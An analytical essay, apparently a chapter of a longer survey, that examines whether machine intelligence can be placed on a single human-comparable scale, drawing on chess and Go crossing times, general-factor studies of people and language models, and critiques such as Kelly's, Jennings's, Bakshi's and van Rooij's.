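Even if language explains why people are so far ahead of apes, machines could get far ahead of people by sharing knowledge much better than language allows. Language is a slow way to share knowledge, and an accomplished surgeon can spend years training a student who never becomes as good. A copy of a program has all the original's skills immediately, and machines might also be able to merge what two of them had learned.

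*How Smart Are Humans?* agrees that copying and speed would give machines great power, but argues that the source of that power matters. People could prevent copies of a machine from communicating freely and still get useful work out of each one. They would not have that option with a single overwhelmingly intelligent machine. In Bostrom's terms, the language objection is a reason to doubt quality superintelligence, but it gives almost no reason to doubt speed or collective superintelligence.

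Another reply is that humans are probably only just clever enough to have built a civilization. In a passage on the quotations site organism.earth, Bostrom describes them as the "stupidest possible biological species" that could start a technological civilization. Evolution changes brains slowly, while technology can transform a species' life in a few thousand years, so the first species capable of civilization would build one before it evolved much further. By the same reasoning, human language is probably a crude early version of what a mind could use to share knowledge.

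This reply makes it likely that people are near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilization, but it does not show how high the range goes. It also depends on the assumption that intelligence was the last requirement for civilization to be met. People lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city, so they may have lacked something else, such as a stable climate or a large population.

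### How long machines took to cross the human range

In a few fields, machines have gone from the level of a weak human player to beyond that of the best. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, has worked out how long this took.

Chess is the clearest case because players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner has about 800, an average player 1500, and the best human rating on record is 2882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program played at about 800 in 1957, although the source for that figure is weak. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning a match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. AI Impacts estimates that programs passed the best human in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and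 the top human rating was 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts later, with a 1984 chess computer rated 1631, slightly better than an average player.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, because they didn't play in rated tournaments. The more recent field is image classification, in which programs name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection. AI Impacts (2020) compares those programs with untrained and trained people, since the task has no champions.

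| Field | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Chess | Slightly above average, 1984 | Above the best players, 2005 | About 21 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | At least 30 years |
| Image classification | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

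None of these machines crossed the human range in moments. The first complete chess program already played at a beginner's level, so almost all of the next half-century's progress took place within the human range.

Chess supports the claim that there is room above human ability. The best program had a rating of 3558 by July 2020, and AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound. But the human range, from 800 to 2882, covers about three-quarters of the distance from a beginner to that program, so the weakest and strongest human players do not appear close together on this scale. The comparison is rough because people and programs earn their ratings in different pools of games.

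How quickly Go programs crossed the human range depends on the starting point. They took about twenty years to go from weak amateur to champion, but the last part of that climb took six months. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

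### Why similar brains don't make for a quick crossing

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people can differ greatly in ability even though their brains are nearly identical. It cites a 1957 study that found a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. These differences are among people who were already good enough to take part, though some of the variation may come from training rather than ability.

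Harmful mutations are one possible reason for such differences, since every generation acquires new ones and natural selection takes time to remove them. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts points out that even a brain-dead person's brain has much the same structure as a healthy one. The forecast that machines will pass quickly through the human range depends on how much work it takes to get from one level of ability to another, and similarity of design is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right.

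Alexander considered whether chess might be a misleading example because brains did not evolve to play it. He imagined a girl whose powerful computer is locked so that it only runs the game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds an extremely slow one out of Minecraft blocks. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, in which case their results show little about the full power of their brains. But he noted that self-driving cars had also spent years between the skill levels of the worst and best human drivers, even though driving relies on vision and coordination, which brains did evolve for.

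He also suggested that machines may seem to stay in the human range for a long time because they are far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. A self-driving car could have superhuman reflexes but handle ice badly, so that its overall driving was about average. As with the Levels of AGI, the time a machine spends in the human range may depend mostly on its worst weaknesses.

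The choice of examples probably makes crossings look slower than they usually are. As a commenter on Alexander's post pointed out, people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance, so there are none for tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Board games make up most of the best-documented cases, and AI Impacts warns that general intelligence may behave differently. It also says that past crossing times would be a less useful guide if machines began to improve themselves.

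Recent progress has been faster than in chess. Machines went from almost nothing to a full score on ARC-AGI-3 in about eight months, although that only required matching a middling player. Legg expects crossing the whole human range to take longer, predicting three to six years between a machine that can do what most people can and one that can match the greatest human achievements, such as new scientific theories, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Yudkowsky has since said that he was wrong about how long machines would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but that this admission didn't concern how much room there is above Einstein.

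## The view that there is no single scale

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about where Einstein belonged on a single scale of intelligence, but neither questioned whether such a scale exists. Critics who do question it see a mind as a bundle of abilities, and think minds differ in which abilities they have as well as in how strong each one is. If they are right, "human-level" isn't a point that a machine could reach or pass.

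### Kelly's objection to the ladder

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He compares the single scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, with fish below reptiles and people at the top. Biologists now draw evolution as a branching tree, with bacteria and people both at the tips because they have survived the same three billion years of reproduction. Kelly thinks minds branch in the same way. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways.

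Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects AI to develop similarly, into many kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways.

"Smarter than humans" can be meaningful even without a single scale, as Carlsmith's comparison of a mansion with a shack suggests. Suppose a person scores 5 for planning and 5 for memory. A machine that scores 9 and 8 dominates the person, meaning that it is ahead however the two abilities are weighted. Whether a machine that scores 9 and 2 is ahead depends on the weights chosen.

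A superintelligence would by definition outperform even the best people on almost every measure, so Kelly's objection is a bigger problem for the term "human-level" than for "superintelligence". The machine that scores 9 and 2 is not at, above or below human level, and most of the machines that companies have built so far are like it.

Trade-offs between abilities could prevent a machine from surpassing people at everything, but only if they were very strict. A trade-off limits what a designer can do with a fixed budget of materials, energy or computation, but a new design can still be better than an old one in every respect. Although a current phone takes worse pictures than a current professional camera, it is better than most of the cameras, music players and navigation devices on sale in 2000. Similarly, a machine with far more memory and computing power than a brain could give up some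 planning ability for better memory and still surpass any person at both.

### Specialists who cannot see their blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists too. Calling human intelligence general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, or that humanity can produce an expert in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because the tasks used to judge generality are things people do. Evolution prepared us for survival in the physical world, and we don't notice most of what we can't do. Bats find their way by echo, for example, but few people think of that as an ability they lack.

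Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is far worse than the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

This is right about Carlsen, but it doesn't show that people and machines have no common scale. We know he is worse than the programs because chess ratings and results let us compare them. "Better than the best human" can have a clear meaning within a single task. The difficulty is in combining performance on different tasks, such as chess and plumbing, into a single measure.

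Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of AGI. A system would qualify if it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, since the list of skills to test is endless. Chollet's measure is similar, but they reject his view that researchers should judge progress against human intelligence.

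Goldfeder and colleagues' definition still needs a human benchmark, because it requires the system to "exceed humans". Measuring learning speed instead of skill doesn't produce a single scale either. A system might learn a language in an hour but take years to learn to juggle, so its overall speed would depend on how much weight each task was given. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

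They also argue that specialists tend to win when resources are limited, so the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. This may be good engineering advice, but it compares a broad machine with specialized machines, not with people. A machine that did both jobs could lose to a dedicated protein-folding program and still be better than every biochemist and every laundry worker. To rule out superintelligence, they would have to show that a broad machine must lose to people.

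### Whether a brain can learn anything

LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every possible environment (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

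Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he regards the human brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis is also less struck by Carlsen's imperfect play than by people having invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that "Demis is right".

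Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

For benchmarks, this is the better argument, because every test has some time limit. Being a Turing machine is also a weak requirement. The cheapest laptop would meet it if someone could keep adding memory, and nobody thinks that makes the laptop as intelligent as Carlsen. Kelly similarly observed in his essay that all computers are equivalent only if you ignore time and storage.

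Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is harder to dismiss. People have learned to do a great many things that evolution never prepared them for, far more than any other animal has. That is a good reason to call them unusually general, though it doesn't mean they can learn everything.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet used to argue that every test needs a scope. To illustrate the theorem, suppose each day is either wet or dry, and two forecasters who have seen two days must predict the third. One always predicts the same weather as the day before, and the other always predicts the opposite.

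| First two days | "Same" predicts | "Opposite" predicts | Who is right if day three is dry | Who is right if day three is wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | Dry | Wet | Same | Opposite |
| Dry, wet | Wet | Dry | Opposite | Same |
| Wet, dry | Dry | Wet | Same | Opposite |
| Wet, wet | Wet | Dry | Opposite | Same |

There are eight possible three-day sequences, and each forecaster is right in four of them. Whatever the weather on the first two days, the third can be dry or wet, so any prediction is right in exactly one of the two possible sequences. When all eight sequences count equally, every rule therefore scores 50 per cent.

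Counting all possible worlds equally amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides each day's weather, but real weather tends to persist. If each day is like the day before seven times out of ten, predicting the same weather as yesterday is right 70 per cent of the time, and predicting the opposite is right only 30 per cent. One method can therefore be much better than another in the real world, even though the two are equal on average over all possible worlds.

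The equal weighting is even stranger for longer sequences. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible weather records for a hundred days, and nearly all of them contain no usable pattern. Most of the problems the theorem averages over are like this. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, but the same is true of any machine that anyone could build, and being unable to predict noise is a minor limitation for both.

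The theorem does not show how much real tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, it would have almost none for each. This assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with the others. But a child who learns to read can then learn history, law and cookery more easily. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but say that it can do harm when the tasks compete.

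### Generality depends on the choice of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) states the objection as a set of theorems. Majumdar defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget. The central theorem is that a system can count as AGI under one distribution but not under another.

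Whether a system passes a test can depend on the mix of tasks. If a system translates well and drives badly, and the pass mark lies between its two scores, it will pass a test made up only of translation and fail one made up only of driving.

Majumdar also shows that a change in the distribution can make a system fail even if most of the tasks stay the same. If $\mu$ is the original distribution, the new one is

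$$\mu' = (1-\eta)\,\mu + \eta\,\delta_{\text{bad}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{bad}}$ consists entirely of a task the system can't do, and $\eta$ is that task's share of the new mix. If the standard allows a system to fail 5 per cent of the time, making the bad task 6 per cent of the mix is enough to disqualify it. Majumdar describes such changes as "arbitrarily small", but the proof requires $\eta$ to be larger than the failure rate that the standard allows. A smaller change would matter only to a system that was already close to failing.

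Like Aguilera Briones, Majumdar objects that comparisons with people leave the people and the tasks unspecified, and calls "human-level" a sociological comparison. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the term without specifying them. But just as we can still talk about speed even though a speedboat is useless on a motorway, we can still compare machines with people as long as we say which tasks and which people we mean.

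The theorem is about whether a system meets a fixed standard, and it has less force when the question is which of two minds is better. Let $\Pi(\tau, M)$ be a machine's score on task $\tau$ and $\Pi(\tau, H)$ the best human's. If the machine's score is higher on every task, then

$$\sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau, M) > \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau, H)$$

for every possible distribution $\mu$. Nobody needs to agree on the mix of tasks to know that the machine is ahead. If the machine is better at only virtually all tasks, there are still some mixes on which it loses, but they have to give a lot of weight to the exceptions.

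### The general factor in people

In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, so a single number for each person captures nearly half of the differences in scores.

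A simplified case shows how the two figures are related. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the largest share of variance that a single combined score can capture is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With twelve tests, this share is about 51 per cent if the correlation is 0.47 and 8 per cent if the tests are unrelated. It also depends on the number of tests, since five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent.

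The general factor is evidence against the idea that human abilities are entirely separate, but it doesn't show what connects them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single mental capacity that might cause it. Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916. Each test might draw on many small processes, and scores would be correlated because any two tests share some of them.

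The general factor also leaves out the abilities people share, because it summarizes how they differ. Almost every adult can cross a cluttered room or tell a cup from a bowl, so tests of these abilities would contribute very little to it. Yet machines have had the most trouble with this kind of task. The factor is therefore a poor guide to the full range of abilities a machine would need to match a person.

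### The general factor in AI models

Since 2023, several researchers have run the same kind of analysis on AI models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). They concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic". Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample and found one strong general factor, along with a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

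Three later analyses had similarly mixed results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor. Krakauer also found one, but only among a few models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found one dominant factor and several smaller ones.

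| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, together 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Not given | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Above 0.8 | One component, 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Five factors, one of them dominant |

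The number of factors depends partly on which tests are analysed. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and findings of one to test collections that don't cover the full range of abilities, and suggests that AI may need different tests from those used for people. Burnell and colleagues had data on few AI models, and their three-factor model fitted those data rather poorly, though a second statistical method gave similar factors. Even so, AI models that do well on one test clearly tend to do well on others, and this tendency looks stronger than it is in people.

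Ilić and Gignac suggest some reasons for this. Their tests were long and very reliable, and models don't get tired or lose concentration. None of the tests measured spatial ability, which would probably have weakened the correlations. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the models.

The more important difference is where the test-takers come from. Krakauer points out that companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping text, and aim for high scores on well-known tests. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, which would produce a strong general factor even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

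Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for a model's size. Controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation is about the same as the figure for people, so size can't be the whole explanation. Better training data or more spending on training could account for some of it.

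Some results also suggest the trade-offs that Kelly described. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. Krakauer found that, on four tests, the main component explained 92 per cent of the variance in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from late 2024, when companies began to build models that reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, so this is very weak evidence that abilities have begun to vary more independently.

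The research group Epoch AI uses a wider range of tests. Its *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories and 0.79 between tests from the same category. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component captured about half the variance. A much weaker second component picked out models that were good at long computer-based tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the most extreme examples.

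Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they work on them all because customers want them all, so the scores rise together. Both worlds would produce much the same test results. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

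If the world is contingent, Kelly and LeCun are right that intelligence is not a single thing that developers can increase. Machines could still overtake people in every ability, one at a time, as long as companies were willing to pay for it.

### Why a scale for models may not fit people

Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. People who took the same tests could be placed on the index only if the tests were related to ability in the same way for people and for models, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. A general factor among models doesn't guarantee this, even if there is also one among people.

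Body size is a simple analogy. People with longer arms tend to have longer legs, and the same is probably true of gibbons, so each species has a general factor of size. But gibbons have very long arms for their legs, so if we used arm length to place a gibbon on the human scale of size, we would badly overestimate the length of its legs.

On a single scale, whoever has more ability should do better on every test, apart from luck. A common scale is therefore ruled out for any two test-takers who each outperform the other on some test for reasons other than luck. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, leading models failed almost completely at games that members of the public had finished, but they could already solve doctoral-level problems that most people can't. Giving the models and an ordinary person one ability score each could not explain both results.

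Later models closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3, and such reversals will become rarer if machines continue to lose their weaknesses. A machine that was ahead of humans on everything could then be ranked above them overall, but the ranking still wouldn't show by how much.

Ilić and Gignac point out that an ability can be general without being high. Psychologists find a general factor among people at every level of ability, and it can exist among weak machines too. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample answered only about half the questions correctly on average. A strong general factor is therefore not evidence that machines are near human level.

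Anyone building a single scale would also have to decide whether to count abilities that people lack. Kanaya and Magine (2024), in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations of General Intelligence?*, call this the "scope challenge". Few people would call a calculator intelligent for multiplying large numbers, but a machine that can translate among several hundred languages in seconds is harder to ignore. Counting such abilities in full could give a very high total to a machine that is worse than most people at ordinary tasks, while excluding them would leave out some of the most important ways machines might surpass us.

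### Uneven abilities within AI research

Machines can be far better than experts at one part of a job and worse at another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts.

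In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a skill that seems closely related. They asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert judgements 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, coin tosses would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best of these results is weak evidence of any ability to judge proposals.

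We would expect a person who was better than 24 experts at choosing experiments to be a decent judge of research proposals. The two studies didn't test the same set of models, so they don't prove that any single model has the first ability without the second. The tasks also differ in feedback, since a model that runs an experiment can adjust to the results, while a model that compares two proposals has only its own judgement to go on.

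OpenAI's coding agents were also much better at checking training runs than at writing inference code, but this contrast is harder to interpret because checking may be easier for people too. To find out whether the agents' abilities are uneven by human standards, OpenAI would need to give both kinds of task to the same group of people.

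## The view that superintelligence claims need a theory of natural intelligence

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can test one against people. Anyone who predicts one has to reason from the minds and machines we already have, and some critics think this requires a theory of how minds are organised and what limits them. A forecaster who doesn't know what limits human thought can't be sure that a machine would avoid the same limits.

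### Meaning and evidence

Some of these critics say that without a theory of natural intelligence, the word "superintelligence" has no clear meaning. Others say that even if the meaning is clear, nobody has good grounds for expecting such a machine. A claim can have either fault without the other. For example, the claim that there are fish under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa has a clear meaning but no evidence behind it.

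Keith Adams, who writes for the investment firm Pebblebed, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that apocalyptic predictions about AI rest on intuitions about intelligence, which has no technical definition. Adams prefers computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as they get bigger. A scale based on this classification would be criterion-referenced.

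*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, asks in what ways a superintelligence would be superior. Bostrom's answer includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chapter agrees that more of these would be useful, but finds few details about how they would end poverty or stop global warming. It also doubts that more ability is always better. A machine with every possible cognitive ability might calculate for so long that its answer to climate change came too late. A useful one would have to ignore most of the information available to it, as animals do.

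A forecaster can answer most of this complaint, like Majumdar's objection to "human-level", by naming the tasks and the people the machine will be compared with. For example, the claim that a machine will design better bridges than any engineering firm is clear enough without a theory of intelligence. The complaint still applies to the claim that a machine will have more general wisdom than anyone, because people don't agree on who is wisest.

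The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that without a "plausible grounding theory", fluent language gives us no good reason to expect social skill or scientific creativity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broader abilities. The general factor among AI models partly answers this, since researchers can use it to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. But the correlations behind that factor come from existing models and tests, and a superintelligence would be well outside that range.

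A good theory of minds could fill this gap. Three attempts at such a theory have led their proponents to doubt that machines will far surpass people, or even match them.

### Eight modes and no ninth

Bernard Jennings defines intelligence as the capacity to "resolve incoherence under constraint". Any mind has limited resources, incomplete information and conflicting demands, and has to make something stable out of them. Jennings recognises constraints on resources, information and structure, and four ways to deal with them: reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation. A student with two essays due on the same morning might reallocate time from one to the other, or reinterpret a question so that it needs less reading.

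According to Jennings, these types and mechanisms produce exactly eight modes of intelligence. Once a mind has all eight and has tuned them as well as possible, it has nothing further to acquire. More speed and memory would let it reach more outcomes, but by the same operations. Jennings therefore thinks that people who predict superintelligence are describing "super-equipped intelligence", and compares it to a dragster and our intelligence to a bicycle, since the dragster is much faster but both are wheeled transport. A machine that improved itself would only tune the eight modes better. On this view, the danger comes from familiar kinds of malfunction happening at electronic speed and on an enormous scale.

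Three types of constraint and four mechanisms make twelve combinations, so the claim that there are exactly eight modes depends on the reason for removing or merging four of them. The categories also need defending, because it isn't obvious why restructuring and reorganisation are two mechanisms rather than one, or why there couldn't be a fifth. Jennings puts the burden of proof on critics by asking them to describe a ninth mode. But categories this broad can fit almost any example, so a critic's failure to find a ninth mode is weak evidence that the list describes how minds work. Without an independent argument for the categories, the list looks largely stipulated.

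Even if Jennings's list of eight modes were provably complete, it would not put a ceiling near human ability. Every chess move either captures a piece or doesn't, so that list of kinds is complete, yet programs beat the world champion because they choose better moves. Jennings's ceiling is a mind with all eight modes perfectly tuned, and people may be far below it.

Animals raise a similar difficulty. A mouse also reallocates its effort when food is short and reinterprets a smell when a cat appears. If mice have the same modes as people, a mouse differs from a physicist only in tuning and equipment, and a gap that large between people and machines would satisfy nearly everyone who predicts superintelligence. If mice lack some of the modes, then minds can gain new ones, and the theory has to explain why that stopped with humans.

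Jennings's theory, if correct, would rule out machines that differ from people in kind, with abilities that people could not match even with unlimited time, memory and notes. That would count against the strongest version of Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but not against speed or collective superintelligence. Jennings makes a separate claim that an answer nobody could ever learn to follow would not be intelligent at all. The usual definition of superintelligence requires only performance far above the best human's, which better equipment might be enough to achieve.

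### Twenty-three constraints

Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, presents a longer list and a less sweeping conclusion in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). Bakshi began with thirty candidate requirements for general intelligence and reduced them to twenty-three, mostly by merging those that overlapped. Each remaining requirement had to be necessary for any general intelligence, independent of the others, specific to a level of description, and supported by at least two research traditions. Bakshi drew on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and examined six of the requirements in detail.

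| Constraint | What a general intelligence needs, according to Bakshi | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Words with a connection to the things they stand for | Contact with the environment |
| Causal reasoning | The ability to work out what an intervention would change | Computation |
| Embodiment | Concepts and values that a body has helped to form | Biology and emotion |
| Cultural transmission | A part in extending knowledge across generations | Culture |
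| Institutional intelligence | A part in rule-governed bodies such as courts | Institutions |
| Incentive compatibility | The ability to reason about other agents' secrets and interests | Incentives |

Bakshi thinks the levels matter because nobody can reduce a constraint at one level to a constraint at another. This extends the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1974 argument about sciences such as economics. Money can be coins, paper or entries in a database, so no law of physics picks out all money and nothing else, and economists need their own concepts. Bakshi infers that progress at one level will not carry over to the others, and that neither a single advance nor simply making models bigger will produce AGI. Bakshi doesn't claim that AGI is impossible.

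This inference goes too far. Physics can't replace economics or law, but a single invention, the printing press, changed trade, courts and science. Bakshi argues more carefully that fully explaining one constraint would not explain another. Even if that is right, engineers can produce an ability without explaining it, and one change to a model could improve several abilities that need separate explanations.

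Unlike most writers on this subject, Bakshi lists five predictions and what would refute each of them. One is that progress on symbol grounding will not transfer to causal reasoning. Researchers could measure symbol grounding with questions about pictures and causal reasoning with questions about interventions, then rank models on both. Bakshi would consider the prediction refuted if the two rankings correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within the same twelve months.

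That threshold is close to the correlations of about 0.7 that Epoch AI and Ilić and Gignac found between different tests. Those figures come from comparing individual models, many of them closely related, and Bakshi asks for separate families to avoid this problem. But with only ten families, if their rankings had a correlation of 0.7, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

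A high correlation also wouldn't show that one ability had helped the other, because companies might have worked on both separately, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. A better test would be to train a model on grounding alone and see whether its causal reasoning improved.

Later results have weakened Bakshi's main example. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored about 87.5 per cent on the first ARC test. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025, reasoning models scored between single figures and about 20 per cent, and the best entry in that year's competition reached around 24 per cent. Bakshi took this drop as a sign that computing power can saturate a test without supplying the ability it is meant to measure. But by November 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its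 Head Gets Dumb*. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started low and recovered within months. The drop on each new test supports Bakshi's view that a good score can overstate an ability, but the speed of each recovery makes a fixed barrier an unlikely cause.

A theory built on human minds may also describe people rather than intelligence in general. Bakshi accepts this risk because humans are the only available example, and admits that embodiment and social intelligence are less clearly necessary than grounding and causal reasoning. Some of the legal requirements aren't about ability. Bakshi argues that a machine with ungrounded symbols could not be a witness or a party to a contract. Even if that is right, the machine could still draft better contracts than any lawyer.

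### A proof about learning to be human-like

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows so fast with its size that no computer could handle large cases. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, Guest says that engineers would run out of natural resources long before they got close.

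The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them, with no errors or gaps, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her task is to find a program that fits on her computer and behaves roughly like a human.

The standard for "roughly" is very low. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the ones that a person might show in situation $s$. The program $A$ has to satisfy

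$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

where $n$ is the length of the description of a situation. If there are a hundred possible behaviours and five are human-like, random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to do better by some margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin can shrink as situations get more complex, so long as it doesn't shrink too fast. With situations a thousand bits long, a tenth of a percentage point could be enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

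The proof connects her task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is 0 or 1, and promises that either a small, fast program can predict $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no small program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. The rest of the proof is by contradiction.

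1. Suppose some fast method can learn human-like behaviour from examples.
2. Give that method pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as what a person did.
3. Run it several times and test the resulting programs on new pairs.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method can't exist.

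van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. The supposed method learns from human behaviour, but the proof runs it on pairs that may have nothing to do with human behaviour, so it could work perfectly on human behaviour and still fail on those pairs. To get a contradiction, the proof has to assume a method that can learn any pattern a small, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have long known that no such method exists. Some patterns, such as the output of the scrambling functions that cryptographers use, are easy to generate but practically impossible to learn from examples.

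Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and a learning method can take advantage of such regularities. Guerzhoy shows why this matters by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels on photographs in ImageNet". Nothing else in the proof has to change, so it would show that programs can't learn to label those photographs, which they learned to do years ago. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

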